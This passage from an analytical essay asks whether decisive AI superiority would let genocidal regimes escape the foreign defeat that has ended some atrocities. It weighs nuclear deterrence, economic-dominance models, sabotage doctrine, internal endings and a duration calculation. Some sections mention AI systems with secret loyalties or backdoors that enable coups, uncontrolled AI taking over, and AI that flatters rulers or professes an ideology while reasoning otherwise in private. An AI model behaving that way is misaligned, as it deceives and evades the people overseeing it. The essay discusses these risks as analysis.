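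Missile defence would also need many interceptors, because most of those in orbit are in the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that destroying one North Korean missile reliably would take more than 1,600 of them. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. A rich country could afford the system at a tenth of that cost, $350 billion, but Russia could still overwhelm it. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

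#### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Most of what Pimpale describes would take years to build, and rivals would see it being built and add missiles, submarines and decoys in the meantime. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. They worry especially that a country could suddenly get better at analysing intelligence it already collects, because its rivals might not notice.

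The two sides also differ over who can better afford a long contest. Pimpale expects a lagging country to pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. Winter-Levy replies that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Both could be right for a while, since netting and decoys are cheap, but a country with no AI industry would have to keep adding them against an opponent whose costs kept falling. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a lagging country more time. It predicts that China will use that time to improve its own AI and remain safe, that Russia will decline slowly because it has almost no AI industry, and that the smaller nuclear powers will be the easiest to disarm.

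It is also unclear how sure a leader would have to be before attacking. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of China's warheads, about 60 would remain. Most academic specialists think that is more than enough to deter anyone, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by relying on an AI system to have found every weapon, since nobody could test in advance whether it had. She and Winter-Levy also think that ethical and political norms would restrain leaders, as they did when the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not.

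These restraints are weaker for a genocidal regime. The American monopoly is a single example, and it involved a democracy. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, and Pol Pot raided a neighbour whose army was far larger than his. In a comment under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author argues that a government which cares little about its own civilians would risk a strike with a smaller lead. Such a government would be more likely to attempt a disarming strike and to misjudge its chances of success.

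The debate matters little to people living under a nuclear-armed regime, because foreign armies would stay out whoever is right. It matters far more to refugees, exiles and the regime's neighbours, because other nuclear states can go on protecting them if deterrence holds, but perhaps nobody can if it fails in the regime's favour.

### Whether a country could win by outgrowing the rest

A state might also become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, starts from the idea that AGI would let a country turn its output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He represents this with the equation

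output after *t* years = *Y* ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

where *Y* is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger economy pulls further ahead every year. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and grows by 10 percent a year at first. A rival that starts at 40 would then grow by 6.7 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
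|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output by the tenth year, so no real economy could follow it all the way. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Davidson then adds trade, so the largest trading bloc wins, not simply the largest country. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent.

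The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and Davidson is least confident about this step. Other countries can copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping foreign factories build robots. Only a very disciplined government would forbid that. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do so, and so might an alliance trying to leave its authoritarian rivals behind. If a country did get far ahead, it could make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of space, which far exceed those on Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

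#### RAND's simulations

The economist Tobias Sytsma built a more detailed model for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leading bloc and a lagging one and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely each uses AI, and in computing hardware. He assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. In simplified form, the gap in quality changes as follows:

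yearly change in quality gap = head start + λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

If λ is negative, the laggard copies the leader and the gap tends to close. If λ is positive, AI is improving itself and the gap widens on its own. β represents what the leader learns by using its AI more. Wider use also brings in money, which the leader can spend on hardware.

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of the runs, the leader had at least 100 times the laggard's income within twenty years. That share ranged from 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the initial head start and how quickly investment responded. The two blocs tended back towards equality in only about a fifth of the runs.

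As Sytsma says, these percentages are not probabilities. They depend heavily on the range he chose for λ, −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that AI improved itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the rest. The model therefore gives good reason to think that self-improving AI would produce lasting dominance, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely self-improving AI is.

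Sytsma also tested what happens if the laggard starts to resist once the gap reaches fivefold. The strongest package, which combined tight controls on computing chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI. With self-improving AI, it did so in only 12 percent of cases, or about 25 percent if the laggard acted earlier.

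Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force, and Sytsma writes that an economic advantage does not by itself let a state coerce others, so neither is describing military dominance. North Korea's survival supports Sytsma's point, since it has held out against opponents a thousand times richer, a gap ten times as large as the one in his most extreme category. A genocidal regime whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's would be very hard to hurt with sanctions and could buy a great deal of military power, but it would still have to deal with the submarines.

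### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Outsiders might act before a state gets that far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying, move on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors.

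Sabotage would leave the regime in power and would not stop killing already under way, but it would help future victims by keeping a later invasion possible. Past invaders fought largely for their own security, and a country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have at least as strong a motive.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks rival governments could not see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A government that misread the evidence could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

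*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections would reduce them. David Abecassis had warned that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. The paper responds that most projections give months to years.

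Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, that the threat gives a state little reason to stop. A government loses its project whether it abandons it or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. This seems right about deterrence, but sabotage can delay a project even when the threat of it deters no one, and preparing for attacks would use up money and time that the project needed.

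Other researchers want to avoid preventive attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes making countries more resilient, so that reaching AGI second would be less frightening. Both ideas might make war between the great powers less likely, but restraint depends on trusting the other government, and resilience would protect the regime's rivals far more than its own people.

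A bigger problem for the victims of a future genocide is that governments would have to act while the regime was still only a competitor, when the evidence of danger was weakest. The European democracies failed to act against Hitler at that stage. A murderous government could also use sabotage itself to hold back the countries most likely to stop it.

The US government does not seem to have decided when it would act against a Chinese AGI project. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended that officials rehearse the choice in a scenario exercise, including what would prompt them to act and what form the action would take.

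### AI in the hands of those who would intervene

The argument so far has assumed that the genocidal regime has the best AI, but a government willing to intervene might have it instead. AI could then remove the protection that nuclear weapons now give some regimes. North Korea is the obvious candidate because it has a small nuclear arsenal and prison camps that have outlasted two rulers. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that South Korea already plans to strike the North's nuclear forces with conventional weapons if necessary, and asks what would happen if the South acquired much better systems for tracking them.

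An attempt to use such systems could still end in disaster. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. AI may also help the side that is hiding its weapons, for example by feeding false images into an enemy's satellite data or steering underwater drones that imitate the sound of a submarine. The Modern War Institute therefore expects any decisive lead in finding weapons to be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

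AI could let countries intervene against regimes without nuclear weapons with fewer deaths among their own soldiers. That could reduce the caution that kept NATO's aircraft at high altitude over Kosovo. Goldstein and Salib imagine a country with AGI deploying millions of combat drones, each flown by an AI as skilled as a great fighter pilot. A government with such a force could enter a country like Sudan without expecting to lose many soldiers.

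An outside power able to win the war would still need a reason to intervene, and none has yet found one in Sudan. Victory may not end the killing, which continued in Uganda after Idi Amin fell. Drones might hold ground for an occupying power, but it is hard to see how they would build a government that the population trusted.

### Who leads in late 2026

No state had decisive AI superiority in late 2026. The strongest public models came from American companies, and Chinese developers were some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The newest model in that comparison dates from December 2025.

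Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described a closer race. It found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The two findings are partly compatible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured lag also depends on which models are compared, because new models arrive in jumps.

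The United States also leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion according to the Index. Caixin Global (2026) reports that China leads in robots. That lead would matter for the kind of growth Davidson describes, which depends on building machines as well as designing them.

A seven-month lead is far too short to disarm China or Russia with the weapons that exist today. It could matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. In Sytsma's simulations with fast investment, a three-month head start produced a hundredfold income gap in 46 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for a two-year head start. But at present followers can also catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, so even a government with no leading AI company can run a near-frontier system if it has the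 chips.

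## Whether endings from within would still occur under AI-backed rule

Even if no foreign army could defeat a regime, its ruler might die of old age, rebels might take its capital, or its leaders might decide that killing no longer served their purposes. Endings like these have stopped far more atrocities since 1945 than foreign armies have. The fourth premise is that they would not make up for the loss of foreign defeat as a way of ending atrocities.

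The premise holds as long as none of these endings becomes more common, so it does not require AI to block any of them. If AI helped a ruler crush revolts, the outlook would be worse than the premise requires.

A government could also have military superiority over other countries and still depend on its own people. It might be able to find every enemy submarine but still rely on human police, camp guards and train drivers. As long as it did, most endings from within would remain possible. The argument that AI would prevent them is much stronger for a regime that has also automated those jobs.

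### The ruler's death

Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, such regimes ended either through foreign defeat or because a new leader relaxed the system, as Nikita Khrushchev did after Stalin. Caplan argued on Econlib in 2005 that rulers find it hard to produce heirs who will carry on the system. A state that isolates itself falls behind its rivals, he wrote, so it has to expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites his later argument that Soviet party members lost faith because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier".

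A decisive lead in AI would weaken this argument. A regime that far ahead would not need foreign ideas to keep up, so it could raise its future leaders in isolation. If it was also richer than its rivals, contact with them would do less to undermine belief in the system. Caplan saw movement towards world government as the great political danger because it would leave no free countries for comparison. A large enough lead in AI could have much the same effect even if free countries still existed.

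Heirs have had other reasons to kill less. Stalin's colleagues wanted to stop fearing for their own lives. A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that a dictator removes everyone as ruthless as himself, so his successor is milder. The same contributor thinks North Korea escaped this pattern because a ruling family can select a brutal son, though another reader doubts that heredity is that reliable. Few regimes can copy the Kims. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 non-monarchical autocrats who held power after the Second World War. Elites accepted a ruler's son where no party had chosen a leader before, but where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually did too.

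#### Living longer

AI might speed up medical research enough to keep dictators alive much longer, but this would make little difference to how long most of them rule. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose office in other ways first.

That average is a poor guide to a ruler whom nobody can remove. Suppose a dictator has a 10 percent chance each year of being overthrown and a 2 percent chance of dying of old age. He would last about eight years on average, and abolishing ageing would add less than two. If AI cut the risk of overthrow to 1 percent, he would last about 33 years, and abolishing ageing would extend that to 100. Stalin and Mao were already closer to the second case.

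#### Leaving an AI in charge

A ruler could also try to keep his death from ending his regime. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare lists foreign competition, internal resistance and succession as the three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. He suggests that AI could overcome the problem of succession by pursuing a dictator's goals after he dies.

Finnveden and colleagues explain how this might work, assuming AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The ruler would spend a long time discussing hypothetical cases with such a system, until it could judge situations he had not foreseen. The government would keep copies of the system in many places and use error correction, which lets computers detect and repair damaged data, so that no local accident could erase or alter them. Other AI systems would run the army, the police and the ministries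 according to the same goals.

These systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. The paper proposes several remedies. For an important decision, the government could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know. It could take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. It could also keep all the copies away from questions that might change their goals, even if that meant giving up philosophy or technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution like this could last for millions of years if no outsider were strong enough to interfere.

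They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure that AI would reliably keep its goals than that a government could preserve a record of them. Nobody knew how to guarantee an AI system's loyalty in 2022, and that is still true. But they point out that a dominant regime would find loyalty easier to secure than a company competing to sell AI would. Human-level systems would be enough, and the regime could run slow, expensive safety checks because it would have no rivals to outpace. The systems would also not need to share the ruler's values exactly.

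The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one. To bind his heirs, a ruler would have to give AI irreversible control of the army, and he would then be trusting it with his own life. If he kept a way to switch it off, someone would inherit that too, along with the kind of motives that led Stalin's heirs to end his mass terror. Earlier rulers have failed to bind their successors. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his monuments names meant to suggest permanence, but the old religion gradually returned after he died.

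An AI instructed to keep a genocidal party in power might do so without continuing the killing. But if it were instructed to rid the country of a particular people, no new leader would take over and reconsider those instructions.

### Refusal by soldiers and officials

Armies or militarised security forces were the main killers in every episode that the SSRC surveyed. Most soldiers obey orders to kill civilians, but some become disgusted or weary after a while, as Pakistan's generals found in 1971. Refusal has probably slowed more atrocities than it has ended, since other perpetrators have found more willing killers or changed their methods. In Rwanda, huge numbers of civilians took part, and the SS adopted gas partly because shooting people at close range distressed its men.

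Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to weaken this restraint. He told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders and that officials can delay carrying out doubtful ones. This spreads power among many people, even under a strong leader. Developers could instead build AI for "complete obedience".

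*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that human security forces tie a government to the wider population. If a government badly harms the people from whom it recruits its soldiers, those soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Hitler partly retreated from killing disabled Germans in 1941 under a related kind of pressure, since the victims had relatives throughout German society. Drones have no relatives among the victims, so replacing soldiers with them would weaken this protection. Minorities whom the army never recruited would lose less, because they had little of this protection to begin with.

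In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and a handful of people gaining sole access to the most powerful models. One of their remedies is to have AI systems refuse to help with a coup.

Refusal of this kind could stop a would-be dictator who depended on AI built by others. It would do less against a government already in power. Murderous regimes usually write their own laws, as Amin did, so an AI that only obeyed the law would do little to protect their victims. An AI that refused to kill civilians whatever the law said would be harder to overcome, but a government that controlled the developer could have it retrained. The time this took would matter a great deal if the killing had already begun.

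People could still refuse to take part in genocide until machines can do the physical work. In the past, rounding up, guarding and transporting victims took very large numbers of people, and software cannot do these jobs without robots. But a regime would not have to replace everyone. It might need only enough machines to force the remaining guards and drivers to obey.

### Splits at the top

Caplan writes in his lecture notes that almost all dictators have had to consider the powerful people around them or risk a coup. The exceptions he gives are Stalin's Soviet Union, North Korea under the Kims and Germany in Hitler's last years, where the dictator came close to ruling alone. Powerful insiders have sometimes ended mass killing. Sudan's assault on the Nuba, for example, stopped partly because the ruling elite disagreed about strategy.

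When elites split, the outcome can depend on whom the army obeys. In Beijing in 1989, according to The New York Review of Books (1991), Deng Xiaoping sided with the hardliners and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the military. In Moscow two years later, the head of state did not join the hardliners, and their coup collapsed. If Deng had commanded an automated army, he would not have needed to persuade any officers.

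AI could also help a ruler discover plots early. 80,000 Hours mentions better lie detection and surveillance, and both would be easiest to use on the few hundred people who work near him.

But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies could make coups more likely, because a plotter might take control through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor or instructions an insider had slipped into the system. A conventional coup needs many officers, any of whom may inform on the others, while a single engineer with the right access might be able to act alone. Few rulers could check the code themselves, so a dictator would have to worry about his engineers, and whatever AI he used to watch them, instead of his generals.

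The theft of an automated army is one way AI might make endings from within more common, which would refute the fourth premise. It would probably matter most in the early years, before a regime had learned to secure its systems. But changing the ruler does not always stop the killing. It continued after the 1985 coup against Obote, and a new ruler who had stolen an automated army would have a force as obedient as it was to the old one.

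### Armed revolt and mass protest

Rebels have ended some of the worst atrocities since 1945, including the Rwandan genocide. Peaceful movements have also removed many governments, as the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in a large study of protest campaigns. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that no internal protest has overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. That pattern is based on only a handful of regimes, but they are the most relevant cases here.

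Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that succeed because the regime's supporters join in or stand aside from those that succeed despite the supporters' determined opposition. Loyal automated forces would prevent the first kind, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the population would prevent the second. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government might not have to fight, because its AI could predict unrest and break it up before it became a threat.

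Rebels have also relied on refuges abroad, which a regime able to coerce its neighbours could close. The loss of outside help would therefore make regimes less likely to fall to rebels as well as to foreign armies, even if they never used AI against their own citizens.

People resisting the regime could use AI too. Clare notes that new technology might help them share information, and downloadable models would be useful for planning and for evading censors. They would be much less useful against drones, unless the rebels could also get hold of chips, factories and weapons.

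### AI that fails its owner

A dictator who relied on AI would be in trouble if it stopped working as he intended. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such a failure would restore ordinary politics. They expect that if people built many powerful AI systems without learning to control them, those systems would end up ruling. That might be no better for the regime's victims and could be worse for everyone else.

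A smaller failure might help the victims, for example by disabling the surveillance system long enough for them to escape, but it could also hurt them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics who insist that their AI agree with them may end up with worse AI than their competitors, or with systems that profess the ideology while reasoning more realistically in private. Flattery killed people during the Great Leap Forward, when Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, and an AI that told Mao what he wanted to hear could have prolonged the famine.

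An honest AI system might have shortened the famine under Mao, because it would not have shared his officials' fear of contradicting him. This would help only where a ruler did not intend the deaths and cared enough to stop them. When Mao did hear criticism, he purged the critic, which suggests he might not have listened to an AI system either.

### When killing costs too much

Strategic shifts account for 16 of the 43 endings that Conley and Hazlett studied, four times as many as foreign intervention. The burden that killing places on a regime is one reason for such shifts, so AI's effect on that burden could matter more than the loss of foreign defeat as a possible ending.

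Many of those burdens would ease. With machines, the regime would have fewer soldiers to pay, supply and keep loyal. Resistance would do less damage, and other countries might be too weak or too frightened to impose sanctions.

The victims' work would also be worth less. A labour shortage led Germany to keep some Jews alive, though a similar shortage did little to restrain the Khmer Rouge. A government with a fully automated economy could kill people without losing production.

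AI would also make the alternatives to killing easier. A government that could watch everyone and arrest the leaders of any rebellion might not need to destroy whole villages. China's mass detention of Uyghurs, for example, has killed far fewer people than Mao's campaigns did. Better surveillance could make such shifts from killing to detention more common, which would reduce deaths but leave the victims under the same rulers, possibly for much longer.

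Abundance might make rulers more tolerant. Finnveden and colleagues think a society with AGI could be incredibly rich, and a very rich government could afford to leave an unpopular minority alone, or even pay it to move. This would help most where the killers wanted land or resources. Nazi planners wanted eastern Europe for German farmers, and a country that could produce unlimited food in factories would have had less use for Ukrainian soil. But the Nazis also regarded the mere existence of Jews as a danger, and wealth would not have changed that.

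### Whether a secure regime would kill less

Many governments have killed civilians because they felt threatened. During Nigeria's civil war (1967 to 1970), some members of the ruling coalition supported genocidal attacks on the breakaway region of Biafra. SSRC finds that the violence subsided quickly once the federal army won. In Ethiopia, Mengistu Haile Mariam's government killed one category of suspected opponents after another in the Red Terror of the 1970s, until he felt secure. When rebellions grew in Eritrea and Tigray in the 1980s, his army used forced relocation and famine against civilians there.

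A regime with decisive AI superiority would have no foreign enemy to fear, and perhaps no rebels either, so it would find repression harder to justify. A reader commenting on Caplan's Econlib post argued that a would-be despot under a world government would lack the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers, an enemy abroad. This is the best argument against the fourth premise, because it gives a reason why killing might stop sooner, or never start, when foreign armies are powerless.

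The strength of this argument depends on how much of the killing is done for security. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* says that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. If he is right, a completely secure regime would still have most of its reasons for brutality, with one fewer reason for caution.

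Caplan may underrate fear, since a government can misjudge what it needs to do to survive. Stalin could surely have kept power without the Great Terror, but he seems to have thought many of its victims dangerous. AI's effect on a ruler like that is hard to predict. Reliable surveillance might reassure him that no one was plotting. It would also expose private jokes and complaints, and he might conclude that he had far more enemies than he had imagined.

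On balance, security would probably reduce killing by governments fighting rebels, a large category. It would have done much less to restrain Hitler or Pol Pot. The argument that security reduces killing is therefore weakest for the regimes where foreign defeat mattered most in the past.

#### When security comes from having killed the victims

Some of the cases that seem to support the security argument are not reassuring, because the regimes felt safer as a result of killing so many of the people they feared. The Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966 ended when the communists no longer existed as a political force. The Ottoman authorities stopped killing and deporting Armenians when they considered their aims accomplished.

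Endings as planned technically count as endings from within, and AI could bring them about sooner. A government might use its records to identify the members of a group, find them with cameras and telephone data, and send machines to round them all up in a few weeks. The atrocity would have a very high ending rate, but almost nobody would survive it. The fourth premise makes sense only if such endings do not count as making up for the loss of foreign defeat. The number of intended victims still alive when the killing stops is a better measure of rescue than how soon it stops.

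### Rulers who want punishment for its own sake

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that some rulers would keep hurting people after they had nothing left to gain. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering achieves nothing. Most people believe this to some degree, but would apply it to only a few serious criminals and stop short of extreme torture. Fanatics may condemn everyone who disagrees with them. The essay cites the torture in Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng, much of which seems to have gone beyond what the regimes needed to extract information or frighten the public.

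The essay's survey measured how common such attitudes are in six countries. Of the 3,082 adults surveyed, 1,084 met the inclusion criteria and were analysed. The key measure was the share who gave all three of these answers: that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever; that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever; and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. That share was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

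The essay warns against taking these figures at face value. The samples came from the internet and did not represent the countries' populations, many people answered inconsistently, and agreeing with an abstract statement is very different from building a torture chamber. The survey also provides little evidence about rulers. Support for creating hell had only a weak correlation (0.25) with sadism. The history of the camps is better evidence that some regimes inflict punishment for its own sake, though it is hard to separate cruelty that leaders wanted from cruelty that guards chose on their own.

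If a ruler did have such wishes, the usual reasons for stopping would not apply. Feeling secure would not make him stop, and wealth would only make the punishment easier to fund. Better advice might not change his mind either, since fanatics, the essay suggests, could still endorse their values after careful reflection. In the past, he would have needed followers, who were often conformists or opportunists and did not fully share his beliefs. With automated guards, he would no longer need them.

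His victims could not even expect the atrocity to end as planned. The Nazis would eventually have run out of Jews to kill, but a ruler who wanted his enemies to suffer for as long as possible would try to keep them alive. Few of them might die in any one year, so a dataset that defines atrocities by the number of deaths could omit this one, just as it might omit North Korea's prison camps.

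## How much longer atrocities might last without outside intervention

Judging by the record since 1945, the average very large atrocity would last about seven months longer if foreign armies could no longer defeat killing regimes and nothing else changed. It would last about ten years longer if domestic defeats and strategic shifts disappeared too. Both figures come from a simple calculation using Conley and Hazlett's dataset. They illustrate how the different endings together limit the length of atrocities and are not forecasts.

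### The calculation

Two atrocities that each last three years make six atrocity-years. In the dataset, the 16 atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average and the other 27 lasted 7.3, so the total is

(16 × 3.9) + (27 × 7.3) = 62.4 + 197.1 = 259.5 atrocity-years

The 43 atrocities lasted 259.5 years in total, an average of 6.0 years each. Dividing the 43 endings by 259.5 years gives an ending rate of 0.166, or a 16.6 percent chance that a given atrocity stops in a given year. The two figures are equivalent, just as a die with a one-in-six chance of landing on six takes six rolls on average to do so.

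Foreign intervention caused four of the endings, so it contributes 4 ÷ 259.5, or about 1.5 percentage points, to the yearly rate. Without those four, 39 endings remain, so the rate falls to 39 ÷ 259.5, or 15.0 percent, and the expected length rises to 259.5 ÷ 39, or 6.7 years. The other rows of the table repeat this calculation with more endings removed.

| Endings that remain possible | Number | Chance of ending per year | Expected length | Share that end as planned |
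|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 16.6% | 6.0 years | 37% |
| All except foreign intervention | 39 | 15.0% | 6.7 years | 41% |
| All except defeats, foreign or domestic | 32 | 12.3% | 8.1 years | 50% |
| Only endings as planned | 16 | 6.2% | 16.2 years | 100% |

Removing foreign intervention alone changes the average length little because other endings are much more common. It would matter more if those other endings were unavailable. If an atrocity could stop only through foreign intervention or because the killers had finished, the 20 endings from those two causes would give an expected length of 13.0 years. Removing foreign intervention would then add more than three years, about five times as much as it adds when every other ending is available. If a regime used AI to suppress revolts and splits, its victims would therefore depend more on the possibility of invasion, which the regime's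 military lead would also remove.

As possible endings are removed, the share of very long atrocities grows much faster than the average length. About 3 percent of atrocities would last more than twenty years if every kind of ending were possible. That share would rise to 4 percent without foreign intervention, 7 percent without any defeats, and 28 percent if atrocities could end only as planned.

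The seven-month average also comes entirely from four of the 43 atrocities. The other 39 would have lasted exactly as long as they did. The calculation treats an old atrocity as no closer to its end than a new one, so each of the four would have gone on for another 6.7 years on average. In Cambodia, about 850,000 more people would have died in that time even if the death rate had fallen to a quarter of its average under the Khmer Rouge.

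### How far the assumptions hold

#### Constant rates

Atrocities that ended as planned lasted little more than half as long as the rest, probably because the perpetrators met less resistance. If every atrocity had the same constant chance of each kind of ending, the two groups would have lasted about equally long.

One way to allow for this is to assume that the 27 slower atrocities could never have ended as planned. Their average length then rises from 7.3 years to 8.6 without foreign intervention, and to 12.3 without any defeats. Averaging these with the 16 quick atrocities gives 6.8 and 9.2 years overall, compared with 6.7 and 8.1 in the table. The main result still holds, but the last row of the table looks too low, because the 27 slower atrocities would never end if their perpetrators could not finish, lose or change strategy.

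Strategic shifts have become more common over time, so figures that pool all cases since 1945 probably understate the chance that a government killing civilians today will change course.

#### Few cases

Because foreign intervention ended only four of the atrocities, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard statistical range for a count of four runs from about one to ten. Without foreign intervention, the average atrocity would last about two months longer at the low end of that range and about seventeen months longer at the high end. Even seventeen months is small compared with how much longer atrocities would last if none ended from within.

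#### Independence

The calculation removes one kind of ending and assumes the others would stay the same. This is probably its weakest assumption, because Conley and Hazlett found that international actors often encouraged and supported the policy changes that reduced mass killing. According to Tufts University, their dataset separately marks the strategic shifts that foreign actors substantially influenced. This influence may come through sanctions, mediation or support for moderates within a regime, and a government with decisive AI superiority could ignore much of it.

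If a quarter of the 16 strategic shifts depended on outside pressure, removing them along with the four foreign interventions would raise the expected length to 7.4 years. If half did, it would rise to 8.4 years. (These fractions are only examples.) Some domestic defeats would not happen either, since rebels often need a refuge across the border. Losing all outside influence would therefore probably add more than the 0.6 years in the table, perhaps several times more.

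#### The threat of invasion

The calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of a possible invasion, which seems to have saved lives in Romania and perhaps in East Timor.

The total duration of mass atrocities is their number multiplied by their average length. Without foreign intervention, the average length would rise by about 10 percent. If removing the threat of intervention also led to 10 percent more atrocities, the total would rise by about 21 percent, roughly twice the increase from longer atrocities alone.

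Fear of invasion can also work in the other direction, as it contributed to Stalin's Terror and to the Khmer Rouge's massacre of the easterners. Neither effect can have been large for most governments since 1945, because few had much reason to expect an invasion. The threat matters most for a regime with a stronger and hostile neighbour, or for one already losing a war, as Romania's was.

#### The missing case of Nazi Germany

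The dataset starts in 1945, so it omits the Holocaust. Adding the Holocaust, counted as about four years, brings the total to 263.5 atrocity-years and the number of atrocities ended by foreign intervention to five. The expected length without foreign intervention then rises only from 6.7 to 6.8 years.

The change is tiny because the average weights the Holocaust the same as the war in Sierra Leone. That is reasonable for a study of how atrocities usually end, but it is little help in estimating how many lives depend on foreign armies.

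### Length, deaths and suffering

A few atrocities account for most of the deaths. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst killed 181 million people, or 68 percent of the total, averaging about 18 million deaths each, compared with 0.8 million for the other 106. Prolonging one of the worst ten by a few years could therefore kill more people than prolonging a dozen of the others by the same time. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 percent of all the deaths. The essay describes many of its estimates and classifications as debatable, but moderate errors would not change the finding that a few atrocities caused most of the deaths.

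How long atrocities last is a poor guide to how many people they kill. By Tufts University's dates, the atrocities under Amin lasted about twice as long as those under the Khmer Rouge, yet even the highest commonly cited estimate of deaths in Uganda is about a quarter of Heuveline's middle estimate for Cambodia.

An atrocity may also be short because the killers finished quickly, as they did with Poland's Jews. In the last row of the table, atrocities can end only as the perpetrators planned, and the expected length is 16.2 years. If AI let perpetrators finish twice as fast, the expected length would fall to 8.1 years, the same as in the row above. But half of the atrocities in that row stop because the perpetrators change strategy, while the faster killers would always finish as planned.

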